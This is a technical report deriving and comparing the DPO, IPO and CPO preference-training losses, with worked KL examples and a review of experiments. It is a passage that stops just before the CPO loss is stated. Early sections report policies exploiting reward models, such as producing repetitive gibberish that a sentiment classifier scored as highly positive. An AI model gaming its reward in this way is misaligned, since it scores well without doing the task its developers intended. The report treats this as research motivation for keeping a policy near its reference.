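# CPO and IPO: two preference-training objectives and how they limit model drift

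## Preference training, the reference policy and DPO

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked one response as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023 by a mostly Stanford-based group, trains on such pairs with a single loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) modify DPO's loss. IPO keeps DPO's frozen copy of the starting model and sets a finite target for how strongly training should separate the two responses in a pair. CPO drops the frozen copy and adds a term that raises the probability of the better response. Both changes affect drift, which is how far training moves the model from its starting point.

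Both abbreviations have other meanings. CPO here is the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is unrelated to Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from safe reinforcement learning. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which they first circulated in 2023, and named it after the identity function in its objective. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, use the same initials for Implicit Preference Optimization, in which a language model grades responses by the probability it gives to the word "Yes" and is then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Their method provides preference labels and does not change the DPO loss.

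### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a distribution a policy, and this report uses the same term for the model being trained.

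Pretraining on a large body of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the policy on demonstrations, which are prompts with good responses, by raising the log-probability of each demonstrated response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the SFT objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it trains the policy to put probability on poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

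Preference training uses comparisons between responses. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, collected 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post. The usual notation is y_w for the preferred response (the winner) and y_l for the other (the loser). The labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

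Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps after SFT. Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give preferred responses higher scores. They then train the policy with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to produce responses that score highly.

### Why training keeps the policy near a reference

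Nearly all of this work keeps the policy close to a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint where preference training starts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages of fiction, using a classifier's positive-sentiment score as the reward. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy continued quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the policy still produced gibberish, only with different words.

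In that example, the policy stopped producing proper English, and it also learned to produce text that the classifier scored far too highly. A reward model fitted to human judgements has the same weakness as the classifier, because it has seen a limited range of responses and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising a summariser lightly against one of their reward models improved its summaries. When they optimised it heavily, its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* still gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for the penalty.

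DPO has no separate reward model, but the same concern applies because its preference pairs also cover only a small part of what a model could write.

Two other reasons to stay close to the base model are to preserve output diversity and to limit forgetting. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling during reinforcement learning when nothing holds the policy near its base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that how much a model loses of its earlier abilities depends on how far its distribution on the new task has moved from the base model's.

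However, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference policy also limits how much it can improve. *Benefits and Pitfalls* finds that training accuracy is lower with the penalty, and that the penalty helps only when the base model is already reasonably capable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports poor human ratings both with no penalty and with a penalty weight of 2. The best weights were around 0.01 to 0.02.

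### Measuring drift: KL divergence in two directions

The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the answer. Reverse KL is KL(policy, reference), an average over the responses that the policy itself gives. Forward KL is KL(reference, policy), an average over the responses that the reference gives. The data can take the reference's place in forward KL.

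Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy splits its probability almost evenly between A and B. One trained policy now gives only A, while another has shifted to C, which the reference almost never gives.

| | Reference | Narrowed policy | Strayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Probability of B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
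| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 1.57 | 0.48 |

For the narrowed policy, reverse KL is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.66 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.62. Forward KL weights each log ratio by the reference's probability instead, which gives 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01) + 0 = −0.34 + 1.91 = 1.57.

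Which policy has drifted further depends on the direction of KL. Reverse KL is larger for the strayed policy, because that policy often gives a response that has very low probability under the reference. Forward KL is larger for the narrowed policy, because that policy almost never gives B, which the reference gives half the time. A claim that a method "limits KL" is therefore incomplete without the direction.

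Forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference can produce. Minimising it therefore forces the model to keep some probability everywhere the data have any, which is why *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it mass-covering. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy can produce something the reference cannot, but it penalises dropped responses fairly lightly. It is commonly called mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two as penalties in training a small model for mathematical reasoning. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the output more varied than the task needed.

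SFT minimises forward KL from the data to the policy, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to an ideal policy, as the derivation below shows. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting, although the names "forward" and "reverse" might suggest the opposite. In a simplified study with bell curves, SFT could forget less when the starting distribution had one peak, but reinforcement learning retained more when it had several, which is probably closer to a language model. The direction of a KL term alone therefore doesn't reliably predict what a trained model will retain.

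### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward objective

To get from pairs to a training objective, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

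Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Certainty would need an infinite difference. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the DPO derivation relies on this. The model also cannot represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways in which human preferences violate the model.

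Given a reward, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

with the average taken over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The positive number β sets how much reward a nat of drift must earn. If the policy may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy reweights each response's reference probability by its reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. For the reference in the table, if response C has a reward of 3 and the others have 0, C's probability rises from 1% to 17% with β = 1 and to 80% with β = 0.5.

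Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a real model has far too many to add up, so nobody can use the formula directly. RLHF instead approximates the solution with reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the DPO loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to avoid both Z(x) and the reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the algebra line by line. The derivation has four main steps.

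1. Divide the objective by −β. Maximising it is then the same as minimising the policy's average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.
2. Add and subtract log Z(x). The expression becomes KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π_opt.
3. Take the logarithm of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
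4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and the preference probability depends only on the policy and the reference.

The quantity left over after the fourth step is the one on which DPO and IPO both work. It is the margin:

h = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The margin h measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response y_w over the dispreferred response y_l than the reference does. It is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model. If training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l, h is ln 4, about 1.39.

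Step 4 gives the probability of the observed preference as σ(βh). Putting the trainable policy in place of π_opt and fitting it by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

L_DPO = − average over pairs of log σ(βh)

Computing the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference. Training doesn't require sampling from the policy or fitting a separate reward model. Each gradient step pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, weighted by β × σ(−βh). The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

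Rafailov and colleagues used an existing SFT model as the reference where there was one. For a dialogue dataset without one, they first fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone and used the result as the reference. A model can have a small KL from such a reference and still have drifted further from the original model.

β plays the same part in the loss as in the objective: a larger β is meant to keep the policy nearer the reference. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response in a pair. DPO fits best when σ(βh) = 0.8, so that βh = ln 4. With β = 0.5, the policy's odds between the two responses end up 16 times the reference's odds. With β = 0.1, a value within the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the factor is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million.

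### A penalty is not a limit

Researchers in this field, including Ziegler and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues, often call the KL term a constraint. Strictly, a constraint is a limit, such as maximising reward while keeping KL(policy, reference) below 10 nats. The objective above contains a penalty instead, so the policy can drift further as long as the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. For a given reward and reference, a suitable penalty weight β will usually produce the same policy as a given limit. But that weight depends on the reward and the reference, so β alone doesn't determine the resulting KL.

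In the three-response example, with β = 1 and a reward of 3 for response C, the best policy has a reverse KL of 0.33 nats. Doubling the reward to 6 with the same β raises the KL to 3.20 nats. A fixed β guarantees only that the best policy's KL is at most its gain in average reward over the reference, divided by β. This is because the best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference, whose KL from itself is zero. The guarantee limits drift only if the reward is bounded. The Bradley–Terry model does not bound it, and when the labels for a pair are unanimous, the fitted reward difference goes to infinity. Azar and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO's regularisation to this.

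Training adds further uncertainty because real runs stop short of the exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β after each measurement, raising it if the KL was above target and lowering it if below, by at most 2% at a time. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 when training for positive sentiment. Unlike β, the target is a value for the drift itself, though the KL can still overshoot it.

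Lambert, by contrast, writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly in DPO, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that β. The evidence from Ziegler and colleagues does not directly refute this, since it concerns reinforcement learning, but the claim seems too strong. β selects a solution for a particular dataset and reference policy, and that solution can have almost any KL. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL regularisation holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy on the way there. The DPO loss contains only margins on the pairs in the dataset, not KL(policy, reference). When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a sentiment task, they gave PPO target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12, but for DPO they could only vary β and measure the resulting KL.

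## How IPO sets a finite target for the preference margin

A fixed β does not determine how far DPO moves a policy, and when every label for a pair agrees, β has no effect on the optimum. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix this. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that is smallest when the margin h equals 1/(2τ). Like DPO's β, τ is a positive regularisation strength, and a larger τ gives a smaller target.

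### Unanimous labels and weak regularisation

If everyone prefers response y to response y′, the Bradley–Terry reward difference r(y) − r(y′) is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of y over y′ by exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ), which is then also infinite. The optimal policy therefore never gives y′, however large β is and however often the reference gave it.

The regularisation weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty. With β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are 4 times the reference's if 80% of people agree, 99 times if 99% agree and 999 times if 99.9% agree.

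Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80% of people would choose y, three labels will all favour y about half the time, and a single label always shows a rate of either 0 or 1. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, report that the vast majority of datasets use one rater or publish only the aggregated preference. They warn against treating one person's choice as a deterministic preference, since it only shows that the true rate needs a better estimate. The DPO loss cannot distinguish one person's choice from a deterministic preference.

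In theory, ordinary RLHF has the same problem, because the reward model that best fits unanimous labels also has infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them, so the reward difference stays finite and the KL penalty can balance it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing RLHF with DPO. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeat it in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, though several of them also worked on the IPO paper.

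The argument is about the minimum of the DPO loss, which real training does not reach. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early limits the overfitting. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note that preferences are almost never deterministic in practice, and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well when they are not. This problem probably matters most when there are few labels for each kind of response and training runs for a long time.

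### The general objective ΨPO

To find where the infinite reward comes from, Azar and colleagues wrote an objective in terms of preference probabilities alone. They call it Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi). The policy maximises

average of Ψ( p(y preferred to y′) ) − τ × KL(policy, reference)

Here p is the true probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y. The average is over prompts, responses y from the policy, and responses y′ from the behaviour policy μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as p rises.

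One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are exactly r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every y, so the objective is then the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when Bradley–Terry fails, as long as some finite reward fits the preferences best, which is not the case when labels are unanimous.

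| Preference probability | Log-odds Ψ (RLHF and DPO) | Identity Ψ (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

When Ψ is the log-odds, raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more than five times as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60, though most people would probably value the second improvement more. Any bounded Ψ keeps the reward finite, and IPO uses the simplest, the identity Ψ(q) = q.

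With the identity, the objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. This is RLHF with a particular reward:

g(y) = average over y′ from μ of p(y preferred to y′)

The reward g(y) is the probability that y beats a typical response from the dataset, so it lies between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in DPO to its unbounded implicit reward, which can outweigh the KL term.

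The bound on the reward also limits drift. The reverse KL between the exact IPO optimum and the reference is at most the optimum's gain in average reward over the reference, divided by the penalty weight τ. This gain cannot exceed 1, so the KL is at most 1/τ nats. If the reference produced the dataset's responses, its win rate is already one half, and the limit falls to 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats when τ = 0.1.

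IPO also does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so it can handle cyclic preferences. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If the dataset contains all three responses equally often, each has a reward of one half and the best policy is the reference.

However, the reward now depends on which responses the dataset contains. A mediocre response can get a high reward under IPO if most of the responses it is compared with are poor, whereas its Bradley–Terry reward r(y) is the same whatever it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference, and uses it to study how the choice of sampling distribution changes the resulting policy.

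### Deriving the IPO loss

Developers could maximise the IPO objective by estimating g with a reward model and running reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues instead derived a loss that needs only labelled pairs. The derivation has five steps and omits the prompt from the notation. It defines s(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), so the margin between any two responses is h(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′).

1. Write down the optimum. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, so its solution is π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( g(y) / τ ) / Z.
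2. Turn the optimum into equations. Divide the formula for y by the formula for y′ and take logarithms. Z cancels, leaving h(y, y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / τ. The optimal policy satisfies this equation for every pair of responses.
3. Turn the equations into a loss. Draw y and y′ independently from μ and average the squared error, ( h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′)) / τ )². The optimal policy has a loss of zero.
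4. Replace the unknown probabilities with labels. Let I be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. The new loss is the average of ( h(y, y′) − I/τ )².
5. Use each label in both orders. A labelled pair gives one term with y_w first and I = 1, and another with y_l first and I = 0. Their average is ½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ], where h is now the margin of y_w over y_l. This equals ( h − 1/(2τ) )² plus a constant.

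The result is the IPO loss:

L_IPO = average over pairs of ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

Step 4 needs justification because the average label for a given pair is p(y preferred to y′), which can be far from g(y) − g(y′). The two losses still differ only by a constant, so minimising either gives the same policy. Expanding the squares gives identical h² terms and squared targets that do not depend on the policy, so only the products of h with each target remain to be compared. Since h = s(y) − s(y′), and two independent draws from μ each win half the time on average, both products average to the mean of (2g(y) − 1) × s(y) over μ, divided by τ.

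This proof requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, a condition many datasets do not quite meet. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from four different language models for each query, according to Chen and colleagues. On such data the IPO loss still has its target of 1/(2τ), but its link to the win-rate objective is only approximate.

Tang and colleagues derive the same loss differently. They treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the reward difference between two responses predicts which one is preferred. A logistic loss leads to DPO, and a squared loss leads to IPO. The reward that minimises the squared loss is g(y) up to scale and an added constant, and this result requires no assumption about how preferences arise.

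The target margin can be finite and still large. With τ = 1 the target is 0.5, which makes the policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one 1.6 times the reference model's. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 and the factor is 148. With τ = 0.01 the target is 50 and the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which in practice hardly differs from the infinite factor that DPO aims for.

Notation varies between papers. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², so their β is 2τ. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes the target as 1/(2β), so its β is τ.

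### The gradient and the uniqueness theorem

The reference is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

gradient of L_IPO = 2 ( h − 1/(2τ) ) × [ gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l) ], averaged over pairs

Training moves against the gradient. While h is below the target of 1/(2τ), the first factor is negative, so each step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. Its magnitude shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance and reaches zero at the target. If h overshoots, the factor becomes positive, and each step lowers the probability of y_w relative to y_l until h returns to the target. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so a pair with a margin of 7 has a factor of 2 × (7 − 5) = 4, and training lowers the margin towards 5.

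Tang and colleagues classify preference losses by how they treat a margin that is already very large. DPO's logistic loss keeps widening it, although by less and less, while IPO's squared loss pushes it back down. The hinge loss used in a related method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), falls between the two because its updates stop once the margin reaches a threshold but never reverse.

The DPO and IPO losses are more alike at the start of training. Near h = 0, a second-order approximation to the DPO loss is a parabola with its minimum at h = 2/β, so DPO initially behaves like IPO with that target. As the margin grows, the higher-order terms become significant, and the DPO loss keeps falling instead of reaching a minimum. Tang and colleagues conclude that, with both losses written in their notation, DPO needs a higher β than IPO for the same strength of regularisation.

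The gradient of the squared error grows without limit as a pair's margin moves away from the target, so a few pairs with extreme margins can dominate an update. A small τ also makes the first updates large, because the factor in the gradient starts at −1/τ. In the published version of the paper, Azar and colleagues multiply the whole loss by τ, which makes the starting factor −1 for every τ without moving the minimum.

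The optimal policy π_opt is provably the only minimum, local or global, of the loss from step 3. The theorem assumes that μ and the reference can produce the same set of responses, and it applies only to policies that can produce that same set. The proof writes the policy in terms of logits, which are unnormalised log-probabilities, one for each response. The loss is then a sum of weighted squares, μ(y) μ(y′) × (logit of y − logit of y′)², plus linear and constant terms. It is bowl-shaped in every direction except the one in which all the logits rise or fall together. Moving in that direction does not change the policy, so the minimum is unique.

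If μ never produces some responses that the reference can give, the loss has infinitely many minima. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust the logit of every response separately. A neural network shares its weights across all responses, and the loss is not convex in those weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that training a language model will find π_opt.

### The bandit experiments

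Azar and colleagues compared IPO and DPO on bandit problems rather than on language models. These problems have no prompt, and the policy only assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of responses. In the simplest case, which they solved analytically, one of two responses always wins and the reference is uniform. IPO's optimum then gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which approaches one half as τ grows.

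In two experiments, Azar and colleagues trained a policy with one adjustable logit for each of three responses, a, b and c. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

The dataset D1 contained one comparison for each pair, with a beating b, b beating c, and a beating c. DPO converged to giving only a, for every regularisation strength tried. Under IPO, strong regularisation kept the policy from becoming deterministic. Solving the IPO loss exactly for D1 with a uniform reference shows how much τ matters:

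| τ | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

No policy can put all three pairs of D1 on target, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the margins of a over b and b over c. The loss is lowest when the margins of a over b and b over c are each two thirds of the target and the margin of a over c is four thirds. In a longer chain of comparisons, the margins between neighbors add up, so the finite target does not cap the margin between responses that raters never compared directly.

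Another dataset, D3, tested what happens to a response that never wins. It contained two comparisons and left out the pair a and c. DPO pushed the probability of the response that never wins to zero at every regularisation strength, while under IPO how far it fell depended on τ. The paper lists the two comparisons as a beating b and b beating a. This must be a misprint, since neither loss would move the policy away from a uniform reference on those comparisons. The second comparison was probably b beating c.

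Azar and colleagues consider the D3 case less disruptive than D1 but much more common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, most responses appear once or not at all, and a response that appears once and loses has no wins. One loss is weak evidence that a response is bad, so they argue that the policy should stay near the reference for such responses.

An appendix to the paper enlarges the problem to 1,000 responses, among which raters have no preference. The reference is uniform, so the policy should stay unchanged. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 random comparisons. In such a sample, about 230 responses have only wins by chance, and about as many have only losses. At low τ both methods fitted this noise, and DPO gave some apparent losers a probability of around e⁻⁵⁷. As τ rose, IPO came close to the uniform policy, while the KL penalty still had no effect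 on DPO. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, the KL divergence from the reference approached zero for both methods as the data grew, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did.

These results confirm that τ controls drift in IPO, while the corresponding parameter in DPO fails to do so. They are weaker evidence about quality, because the reference was the best possible policy in the 1,000-response problem and any method that stayed close to it would have done well.

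The last experiment used four responses with the following probabilities that the row's response beats the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, with τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y4 and DPO favoured y1. They attribute DPO's choice to the preference probability of 0.99, which the log-odds turn into a very large reward for y1.

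The IPO result follows from the averages in the table, but the DPO result is harder to explain. If every pair is equally common in the data, the exact minimum of the DPO loss also ranks the responses by their average win rates, which puts y4 first. Azar and colleagues do not describe how they sampled pairs for this run, and the sampling may account for the difference. Their result shows that the two methods can disagree, but not that DPO generally prefers a response like y1.

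Azar and colleagues wrote that these minimal experiments were enough to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. That claim is too strong, because the experiments only covered problems with at most 1,000 possible responses and no generalisation between them. They did call for tests on language models.

### The target in language-model training

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) tested the target directly in language models in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (this Xu is not the first author of CPO). They first solved an idealised case with two responses and continuous training, in which the IPO margin approaches 1/(2τ) exponentially, while the DPO margin grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

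Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, was trained with IPO at τ = 0.1 and with DPO at β = 0.1. After 2,000 steps, the DPO margin had reached 1,540, while the IPO margin oscillated around its target of 5. Six other models from five families showed the same contrast, with DPO margins between 204 and 629.

However, the IPO margin did not always settle at 5. It ended near 0 on the full MATH dataset of competition problems, at 8.5 on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and at 1.1 on the programming benchmark MBPP. Part of this variation may arise because Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane define their margin without the reference model's log-probabilities. The target of 5 therefore applies exactly only when the reference model gives both responses the same log-probability. The evidence that IPO keeps the margin bounded is thus stronger than the evidence that it reaches the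 chosen value.

They also tested label noise. In theory, flipping even a small share of labels gives DPO a finite optimal margin, because the labels are no longer unanimous. Flipping 5% of the labels reduced DPO's final margin from 1,041 to 114, and flipping 20% reduced it to 64. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that disagreement in real data restrains DPO, although both margins were still far above IPO's target.

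### One target for clear and marginal preferences

When each pair has one label, IPO sets the same target margin, 1/(2τ), for every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) points out that preferences differ in strength. Sometimes the preferred response is only slightly better, and sometimes the other response is harmful or toxic. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO*, the uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true difference is small and weakens it on pairs whose true difference is large.

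The uniformity comes from the data as much as from the loss. In step 2 of the derivation, the ideal margin is (g(y) − g(y′)) / τ, which varies from pair to pair. If a dataset has many labels for a pair and a share q of them favour y_w, the squared error for that pair is smallest at

h = (2q − 1) / (2τ)

An 80% majority then gives 0.6 of the full target, and a 60% majority gives 0.2. With a single label per pair, q is always 1, so the target no longer reflects the strength of the preference. A network that generalises across similar pairs may recover some of this information, since conflicting labels on similar pairs pull its margins towards zero.

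Later methods explicitly set a margin for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) does this for DPO and for SimPO, a related method without a reference model. It gives stronger training signals to pairs with a large estimated reward difference and weaker ones to ambiguous pairs. This approach needs good estimates of preference strength, which IPO does not require.

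### Wrong rankings that the target cannot reverse

A finite margin may also be too small to change which response the policy considers more probable. Chen and colleagues measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the dispreferred one. Rearranging the definition of h shows what a policy looks like when it has exactly reached the IPO target:

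log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) = log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) + 1/(2τ)

If the reference's log-ratio is below −1/(2τ), the right-hand side is negative, and Chen and colleagues prove that a pair with zero IPO loss still has the wrong ranking. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the reference gives y_l about 3,000 times the probability of y_w, a log-ratio of −8. Training to zero loss raises the log-ratio by 5, to −3, so y_l is still about 20 times as probable as y_w. If the reference's log-ratio c is above −1/(2τ), a loss of at most (c + 1/(2τ))² is enough to guarantee the right ranking.

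Large log-ratios of this kind are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences build up with length. Chen and colleagues suggest either a target large enough to overcome the reference's bias on every pair, or a separate target for each pair that depends on the reference's log-ratio. A larger shared target requires a smaller τ, which lets the policy drift further on all pairs, including those the reference already ranks correctly.

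DPO has no such limit on the margin, but this has helped little in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on dialogue preferences, the model had learned to correctly rank fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

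A policy that writes good answers can still rank some pairs wrongly, because a long, detailed answer usually has a lower probability than a short one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together while the policy was near the reference. When the policy was further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

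## How CPO drops the reference model and holds the policy to preferred responses

Unlike DPO and IPO, CPO has no reference model in its loss. At the exact optimum, its added term for preferred responses limits how far the policy can be from the preferred data, but not how far it moves from its starting point.

### Two reasons for changing DPO

In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation, partly to avoid the memory and compute DPO needs to store a second model and run it on every pair.

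The other reason was that SFT trains a model to copy human translations, which are sometimes worse than what a good model already produces. The human translation of one Chinese sentence in their data, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", leaves the abbreviation unexplained. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve, both wrote out the name of the electoral council. An automatic quality scorer rated ALMA's translation above the human one for 73% of sentences translated into English and 42% of those translated from English. A second scorer did so for 60% and 35%.

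Fine-tuning on the better translations would show the model what to write, but not which small errors to avoid. Xu and colleagues therefore built preference pairs. For each source sentence, they averaged the two scorers' ratings of the human translation, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They used the highest-rated translation as y_w and the lowest-rated as y_l, and discarded the third. The dispreferred translation is often a good one with a small fault, such as a missing detail. The trained model was worse when they used artificially scrambled translations as y_l instead.

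### Deriving the CPO loss

The derivation starts from the DPO loss and has four steps.

1. Replace the reference policy with a uniform policy U, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in the margin h then cancel, leaving m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). The preference loss is L_prefer = − average of log σ(βm).
2. Add a constraint. Let π_w be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt. The average of KL(π_w, π) over prompts must stay below a small number ε. This is a forward KL, from the preferred data to the policy.
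3. Turn the constraint into a penalty by minimising L_prefer + λ × KL(π_w, π). The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the price of each nat of KL. Xu and colleagues set it to 1.
4. Simplify the KL. It equals the average of log π_w(y|x) − log π(y|x) over preferred responses. Training cannot change the first part, so only the second part matters.

The result is the CPO loss:

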